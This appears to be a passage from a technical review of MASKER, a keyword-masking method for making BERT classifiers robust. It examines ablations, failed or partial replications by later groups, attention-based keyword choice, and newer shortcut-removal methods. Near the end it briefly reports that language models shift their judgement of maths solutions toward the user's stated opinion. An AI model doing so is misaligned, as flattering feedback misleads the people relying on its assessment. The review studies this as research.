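| 1-vs-rest | Frequency | MKR | 81.3 | 74.7 | 80.9 |
| 1-vs-rest | Frequency | MER | 82.5 | 75.3 | 85.3 |
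| 1-vs-rest | Attention | MKR | 83.3 | 75.6 | 79.3 |
| 1-vs-rest | Attention | MER | 82.6 | 75.8 | 82.1 |
| 1-vs-rest | Attention | Both | 85.5 | 80.0 | 85.6 |

On Amazon, MASKER's AUROC was 7.0 points higher than vanilla BERT's. Changing the output layer alone produced 2.1 of those points. The two losses together added the other 4.9, and each helped on its own.

The sentiment results are less uniform. The 1-vs-rest layer alone improved accuracy only from Fine Food to IMDB, where it accounts for about half of MASKER's gain, and it lowered accuracy in the other five tests. Moon and colleagues justify the layer by saying that it makes the classifier more reliable, but their sentiment results mostly don't support this. From Fine Food to SST-2, the added training improved accuracy by 15.5 points over the layer alone, but MASKER's total gain was 12.4 points because the layer alone lowered accuracy.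 They did not report a run with both losses and a softmax layer, which would have shown whether MASKER needs the 1-vs-rest layer.

This affects one of the two results they highlight in their introduction, a cut in the "generalization gap" (accuracy on the training domain minus accuracy on the new one) from 19.2 to 10.9 points for Fine Food to IMDB. The 19.2-point gap is for the softmax classifier. With the 1-vs-rest layer and no added loss, the published gap is 12.2 points, so the losses would account for only 1.3 points of the cut.

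But the 12.2-point gap on IMDB is doubtful. Added to the classifier's 81.3% accuracy on IMDB, it implies 93.5% on food reviews. The same classifier's published gap on SST-2 implies 96.7%, which is close to what the other BERT classifiers achieved. If 96.7% is right, the gap on IMDB was about 15.4 points. The IMDB accuracies are a safer guide, and they rise from 77.3% to 81.3% with the new layer and to 85.6% with the two losses.

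### Keywords compared with random words

MASKER's central idea is that the choice of which words to hide during training matters. To test this, Moon and colleagues replaced the attention-based keywords with random words. They say that reconstructing random words required small batches because the vocabulary is large, which suggests that this variant could hide any word, much as BERT's pre-training does.

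On Amazon, reconstructing attention-based keywords raised AUROC from 80.6% to 83.3%, while reconstructing random words left it almost unchanged at 80.5%. The choice of words mattered less for the confidence penalty (MER), which gave 81.5% with random words, 82.5% with frequency-based keywords and 82.6% with attention-based keywords.

The pattern reverses for classifiers trained on food reviews. On SST-2, accuracy with random words was 78.8% for MKR and 79.5% for MER, compared with 75.6% and 75.8% with attention-based keywords. Random words also did better on IMDB with either loss. Some of these averages are unstable. For example, the SST-2 accuracy for MKR with attention-based keywords had a standard deviation of 4.0 points over five runs. The runs varied much less for MER, so the advantage of random words on SST-2 is probably not due to chance in that case.

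The full method still has the best average on both datasets, but on SST-2 it leads MER with random words by only 0.5 points, well within the variation between runs. It also uses two losses, while each random variant uses one, and Moon and colleagues report no run with both losses on random words. The small lead could therefore come from the keywords or simply from using both losses. In the four tests that start from film reviews, attention-based keywords beat random words every time with MKR and three times with MER.

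The paper's text is somewhat confusing about the size of the gain. It states that MASKER improves accuracy "from 75.6% to 80.0%" when the classifier is trained on Fine Food and tested on SST-2, and the AAAI version has the same sentence. But vanilla BERT got 67.6%, and the 75.6% is from the classifier with attention-based keywords and MKR alone. The sentence follows a remark about the benefit of MER, so it probably describes the gain from adding MER.

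### Training length and tuning

Part of the gain may also come from MASKER's longer training, which for BERT and ALBERT was about twice as long as vanilla fine-tuning. Moon and colleagues say they trained every model until convergence, but a classifier can stop improving on familiar texts while still improving on unusual ones.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, observed this with BERT. Accuracy on ordinary test data levelled off after about three passes, but accuracy on test sets designed to defeat shortcuts kept rising until about the tenth. On one such set for language inference, their longer training gave 62.5%, compared with 53.8% in earlier work, while accuracy on ordinary data was almost the same. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), which the MASKER paper cites, also concluded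 that the usual three passes are too few, especially for small datasets.

The RoBERTa results partly test whether extra training explains the gains, because RoBERTa was trained for nearly as long without MASKER (ten passes) as with it (twelve). For classifiers trained on food reviews, MASKER improved RoBERTa by 5.3 points on SST-2 and 2.5 on IMDB, compared with 12.4 and 8.3 for BERT and 11.6 and 10.1 for ALBERT. RoBERTa's smaller gains are what one would expect if extra training produced part of the improvement, although RoBERTa also had less room to improve because its baseline was higher.

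Longer training could also explain why every form of masking, even of random words, raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by at least ten points over the 1-vs-rest baseline. It is less likely to explain the Amazon result, because hiding random words in MKR didn't improve AUROC there, assuming those runs were as long as the others. Training a vanilla BERT for eight passes would have tested this directly, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

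It is also unclear how Moon and colleagues tuned their models. They chose among three learning rates and two batch sizes, and split Newsgroups, Amazon and Fine Food into 70% for training and 30% for testing. They don't describe a validation set, a separate portion of the data for making such choices. Shu and colleagues had set aside 10% of the same Newsgroups and Amazon collections for validation. If Moon and colleagues picked settings by their test scores, the published figures for MASKER are somewhat too high, and so are those for the baselines if they were tuned the same way.

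## Did the gains hold up when other groups tested MASKER?

The gains held up only in part in three later papers that ran MASKER as a baseline. MASKER did worse than vanilla BERT in most tests in one paper, gave a small average gain in another, and improved OOD detection on two of three datasets in the third. All three groups were proposing rival methods, so they had more reason to tune their own method than MASKER. Their comparisons of MASKER with vanilla fine-tuning are therefore more informative than those with their own methods, although poor tuning would hurt MASKER more than a simpler baseline.

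### Accuracy in new domains

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *C2L*, ran the original MASKER code on the sentiment and language inference tests from the MASKER paper, holding back 10% of the training data for validation. MASKER scored below their vanilla BERT in seven of eight cross-domain tests and 0.7 points above it in the eighth, Fine Food to SST-2. The largest drops were from 82.8% to 78.3% for Fine Food to IMDB and from 88.1% to 84.0% for SST-2 to IMDB. The other five drops were 1.1 points or less.

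Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2023) also used the official code in *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search*. One of their tests repeats an original MASKER experiment, training on Fine Food and testing on SST-2. The table compares accuracy, in percent, for classifiers trained on food reviews, where MASKER's original gains were largest.

| Tested by | SST-2, vanilla BERT | SST-2, MASKER | IMDB, vanilla BERT | IMDB, MASKER |
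|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | 67.6 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 85.6 |
| Choi and colleagues | 74.4 | 75.1 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Song and colleagues | 70.6 | 72.3 | – | – |

On SST-2, MASKER's gain over vanilla BERT shrank from 12.4 points in the original paper to 0.7 and 1.7 in the two later groups' tests. This is partly because both groups got better results from vanilla BERT, and partly because their MASKER scores were five to eight points lower than the original ones.

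Choi and colleagues attribute the difference in MASKER's results to "dataset settings" but give no details. That explanation is hard to assess because they split Fine Food 70/30 between training and testing, as Moon and colleagues had. Holding back a tenth of the training data doesn't obviously explain why MASKER lost seven points on IMDB while vanilla BERT gained more than five.

Choi and colleagues say that all their results are averages of three trials, but MASKER's standard deviation is 0.0 in every test, while vanilla BERT's ranges from 0.1 to 3.2. Three independent runs are unlikely to agree that closely in all eight tests, so the MASKER figures may come from a single run. MASKER's two language inference scores are also identical to the ones Moon and colleagues published, so Choi and colleagues may have copied them. If so, MASKER falls behind on those tests only because Choi and colleagues'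 vanilla BERT scored two to three points higher than the one in the MASKER paper.

Song and colleagues ran broader tests, using 12 datasets in three groups of four: Amazon reviews of different products, reviews from other sources, and posts labelled as toxic or harmless. They trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on all four in its group. MASKER's average score was higher than vanilla BERT's for 7 of the 12 training datasets and higher than vanilla RoBERTa's for 9.

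Those averages include the test data from the training source itself. Without it, MASKER has the higher average for 7 sources with BERT and 8 with RoBERTa. Across the remaining 36 pairs of training and test datasets for each model, MASKER's average gain is about 0.4 points for BERT and 1.0 for RoBERTa. MASKER therefore still helps on average, but much less than in the original results.

MASKER's effect also varied widely around the average. When BERT was trained on MR, a collection of film reviews, its accuracy on food reviews was 61.0% with MASKER and 70.0% with vanilla fine-tuning. When the training data was SST-2, which also consists of film reviews, MASKER raised accuracy on the same food reviews from 81.0% to 82.7%. Song and colleagues report one figure per test and don't report how much results varied between runs, so a swing like this could be largely due to chance.

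Another large fall, from 83.9% to 77.7% for classifiers trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews, is doubtful for a different reason. In the same table, vanilla BERT trained on electronics got only 75.4% on electronics, over eight points less than on books. A classifier usually does better on its own domain, so some rows may be in the wrong order.

The training schedule may have put MASKER at a disadvantage. Song and colleagues trained every method for five passes through the data, with the same learning rate and a batch size of 64. Moon and colleagues used six to eight passes for BERT with MASKER. The Amazon training sets have 2,000 reviews each, so five passes give only about 160 updates of the network, which may be too few for MASKER's small penalties to have much effect.

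### Detecting off-topic requests in dialogue

*Pseudo-OOD training for robust language models* (Sundararaman, Mehta and Carin, 2022) tested OOD detection on three dialogue datasets. The classes are intents, the things a user might want from an automated assistant. STAR has 104 intents, and its outliers are responses that annotators marked as ambiguous or out of scope. FLOW has 44 intents, and its outliers come from conversations that stray far from the main topic. ROSTD's outliers come from an external source.

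They trained BERT normally for 25 passes, then for one more with MASKER. They scored confidence both by the highest class probability, as Moon and colleagues do, and by the Mahalanobis score, which Kimin Lee, Shin and their co-authors introduced in 2018. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Training | Confidence score | STAR | FLOW | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Highest probability | 68.3 | 61.1 | 91.5 |
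| MASKER | Highest probability | 71.5 | 68.2 | 87.0 |
| Vanilla | Mahalanobis | 76.9 | 73.1 | 99.5 |
| MASKER | Mahalanobis | 79.4 | 73.0 | 99.4 |
| POORE | Mahalanobis | 81.1 | 74.1 | 99.5 |

With the ordinary confidence score, MASKER helped on STAR and FLOW and hurt on ROSTD. The seven-point gain on FLOW is larger than the average gain in the original OOD tests. Sundararaman and colleagues describe a classifier with a softmax output layer, so they probably ran MASKER without the 1-vs-rest layer that produced some of the original gains. If so, the FLOW result is better evidence for MASKER's two losses. They don't report a vanilla classifier trained for a 26th pass, but one more pass after 25 would probably have changed little.

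Changing the confidence score helped more than changing the training. The Mahalanobis score on the vanilla classifier beat MASKER with the ordinary score by 5 to 12.5 points on all three datasets, and it needs no retraining. With that score, adding MASKER gained a further 2.5 points on STAR and nothing on the other two. The MASKER training was a single pass, much less than Moon and colleagues used, so a full second round might have added more.

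Sundararaman and colleagues' method, POORE, modifies MASKER. It keeps the loss for guessing hidden keywords and still hides context words to make artificial outliers. MASKER trains the classifier to make uniform predictions on those outliers, while POORE pushes each masked document's embedding away from the original's, which suits the distance-based Mahalanobis score.

POORE also chooses keywords differently from MASKER, giving extra weight to attention in training documents that lie far from the class averages. When Sundararaman and colleagues replaced POORE's keywords with MASKER's, AUROC changed by less than one point on every dataset. On STAR, however, the false-positive rate at 90% recall was 58.7% with MASKER's keywords and 48.3% with POORE's.

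### Does attention find the right words?

Song and colleagues suggest that MASKER's uneven results come from its use of attention to choose keywords. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace had already raised doubts about attention in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which examined text classifiers built on recurrent networks, an older design than BERT. They found that the words with high attention were often not the words that mattered most by other measures, such as how much the prediction changed when they left a word out. They could also often find a very different set of attention weights that gave almost the same prediction, which suggests that neither set was the reason for it.

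Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged, which doesn't show that a trained network would ever produce such weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to match the original predictions with different attention, the resulting weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler classifier. They concluded that attention can be informative, depending on the task and the definition of explanation.

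MASKER uses attention only to draw up its keyword list, so attention doesn't have to explain each prediction. Choi and colleagues tested fairly directly whether attention is good enough for this. They trained two versions of a simplified method that differed only in how they picked the word to hide. One used MASKER's attention formula, and the other used gradients, which measure how strongly the classifier's loss responds to a small change in a word's embedding.

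Neither way of choosing words is clearly better. Choosing by attention did better in five of the eight cross-domain tests, though many of the differences were within the variation between runs. It did worse on texts that people had minimally edited to reverse the correct label, scoring 90.5% against 91.9% on film reviews and 50.9% against 53.2% on language inference.

The attention version also beat MASKER in five of the six sentiment tests, including by 5.1 points for Fine Food to IMDB. It used the same attention formula as MASKER but a different loss, and it hid the highest-scoring word in each text, whereas MASKER uses one keyword list for the whole dataset. So attention is unlikely to be the main reason for MASKER's poor results in that paper. The comparison by Song and colleagues can't isolate the effect of how words are picked, because their method also differs from MASKER in its losses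 and training examples.

Both groups still went beyond attention and gradients by checking what happens when a word changes. C2L uses gradients only to choose candidate words. For each candidate, a BERT model without fine-tuning suggests four replacements that fit the sentence, and the classifier labels the four new sentences. In a two-class task, C2L accepts the word as a cause of the label if two of the new sentences are labeled positive and two negative. Otherwise it moves on to the next candidate. In the review "celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs", gradients pointed to "celebrity", while the check selected "not".

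C2L then trains the classifier on three versions of each text. It pulls the embedding of the original towards that of a copy with an unimportant word hidden, and pushes it away from that of a copy with the important word hidden. This gave 77.5% for Fine Food to SST-2 and 84.8% for Fine Food to IMDB, compared with 72.9% and 82.3% for the version that used gradients without the check. The check adds about five hours to training on SST-2, and it still relies on the predictions of a classifier that may itself be biased. C2L uses four replacements so that one wrong label has less effect.

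Song and colleagues point out that changing one word is sometimes not enough. In "A interesting and important film", replacing "interesting" with "boring" makes the sentence contradict itself. Their method, ACWG, therefore searches for groups of up to three words. It replaces each word with its antonym, or with a blank if it has none, and ranks the groups by how much the predicted probabilities change. In Song and colleagues' own tests with BERT, ACWG reached 76.4% when trained on Fine Food and tested on SST-2, against 70.6% for vanilla fine-tuning and 74.0% for C2L. ACWG also had the highest average for every training source.

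### Shortcut research in 2025 and 2026

Research on shortcuts in text classifiers has continued, but newer papers mostly no longer compare their methods with MASKER. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent counterpart to its sentiment experiments in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*. They used the same three review collections and the same three pre-trained models, but neither cited nor tested MASKER.

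They start from the problem that removing a word to measure its effect can understate that effect. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", removing "excellent" changes little, because "marvelous" still makes the review positive. In reviews of Kindle books, they found that the average effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had as many negative words as positive ones, but 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative ones. A method that keeps only words with large effects could therefore discard "excellent" as irrelevant.

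Their method, CPNS, instead estimates two probabilities for each word. One is the chance that a positive review containing the word would stop being positive without it, and the other is the chance that adding the word would make a negative review positive. For negative words, the labels are reversed. CPNS assumes that a word always pushes sentiment in the same direction, an assumption that fails in phrases such as "not excellent". It still uses attention to choose the candidate words.

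With BERT, CPNS raised accuracy from 74.8% to 77.8% for Fine Food to SST-2 and from 76.9% to 78.3% for Fine Food to IMDB. Across the six cross-domain tests, its gains for BERT ranged from 1.4 to 3.1 points, much closer to what later groups found for MASKER than to the 12.4 points in the original paper. For Fine Food to IMDB, Cheng and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy with plain BERT as Moon and colleagues (77.3%), while Choi and colleagues got 82.8%. Differences in how laboratories train plain BERT can therefore affect accuracy as much as the methods they are testing.

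Other researchers have worked on the network's internal features instead of single words. Zhou and Zhu's *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024, published at NAACL 2025) first fine-tunes BERT to make its final features as independent of each other as possible, then retrains only the last layer. The retraining gives more weight to the kinds of example that the first-stage classifier got wrong, and favours features whose removal would change a correct prediction.

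They measure success by worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the subgroup of texts it handles worst. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, the groups depend on the label and on whether a comment mentions an identity such as gender or race. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 70.7% on CivilComments and from 67.9% to 75.2% on language inference, while average accuracy fell by 2.6 and 1.7 points, respectively.

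A simpler method that retrains a classifier with extra weight on its earlier mistakes had already achieved much of that improvement, reaching 69.3% and 72.6%. The idea is close to *Learning from Failure*, from Shin's group. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once and did not include MASKER, so their results don't show which approach is better.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, address a question that MASKER leaves open, namely whether a trained classifier actually uses a suspicious pattern. In MNLI, a large language inference dataset, the word "never" is associated with contradictions, but this alone doesn't show that BERT relies on it. Their procedure has four steps:

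1. A large language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that can check any text.
2. Statistical tests keep only the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model edits each pattern out of a sample of texts while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction shifts.
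4. The confirmed patterns define balanced groups of examples for retraining.

On MNLI, the third step confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa did not use the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT relied on, although both had trained on the same data. A keyword list based only on the data, such as MASKER's frequency-based list, would miss this difference. Retraining improved accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set designed to make shortcuts in language inference fail.

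Ravuru and Srivastava found no pattern that sentiment classifiers exploited on SST-2 or IMDB, and retraining on the unconfirmed patterns didn't help. This fits the small gains that Moon and colleagues reported for classifiers trained on film reviews. It doesn't rule out shortcuts in food reviews, where they reported their largest gains, or shortcuts that the language model didn't propose.

All of these experiments fine-tune BERT or similar models, but many developers now classify text by prompting a large language model. Such a model may never train on the labelled dataset, so it has less opportunity to learn that dataset's keywords, but it can use other shortcuts. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) studies two of these. In one task, the model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the shortcut is a closing sentence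 in which the user calls the solution correct or incorrect, or expresses uncertainty. Earlier research had found that language models shift their feedback on such solutions toward the user's opinion. In the other task, the model sorts biographies into attorneys and paralegals, and the shortcut is the person's gender.

MASKER's keyword list would not capture either shortcut well. The opinion is a whole sentence whose meaning depends on how ordinary words combine, and a biography can reveal gender through many names and pronouns.
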